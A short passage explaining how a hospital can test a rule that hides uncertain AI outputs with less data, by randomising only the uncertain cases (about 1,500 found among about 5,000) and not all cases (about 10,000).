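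Testing a rule can take less data than confirming the pattern behind it. The hospital needs to know whether the new rule leads to better decisions than the old one, which doesn't require proving that the AI's effect differs between groups. Because the two rules differ only in some cases, researchers can test just those. In the example, where the new rule hides uncertain outputs, they would show or hide the output at random in uncertain cases only. They would need about 1,500 uncertain cases and would have to go through about 5,000 cases to find them. If they applied the old and new rules at random to all cases, they would need about 10,000.
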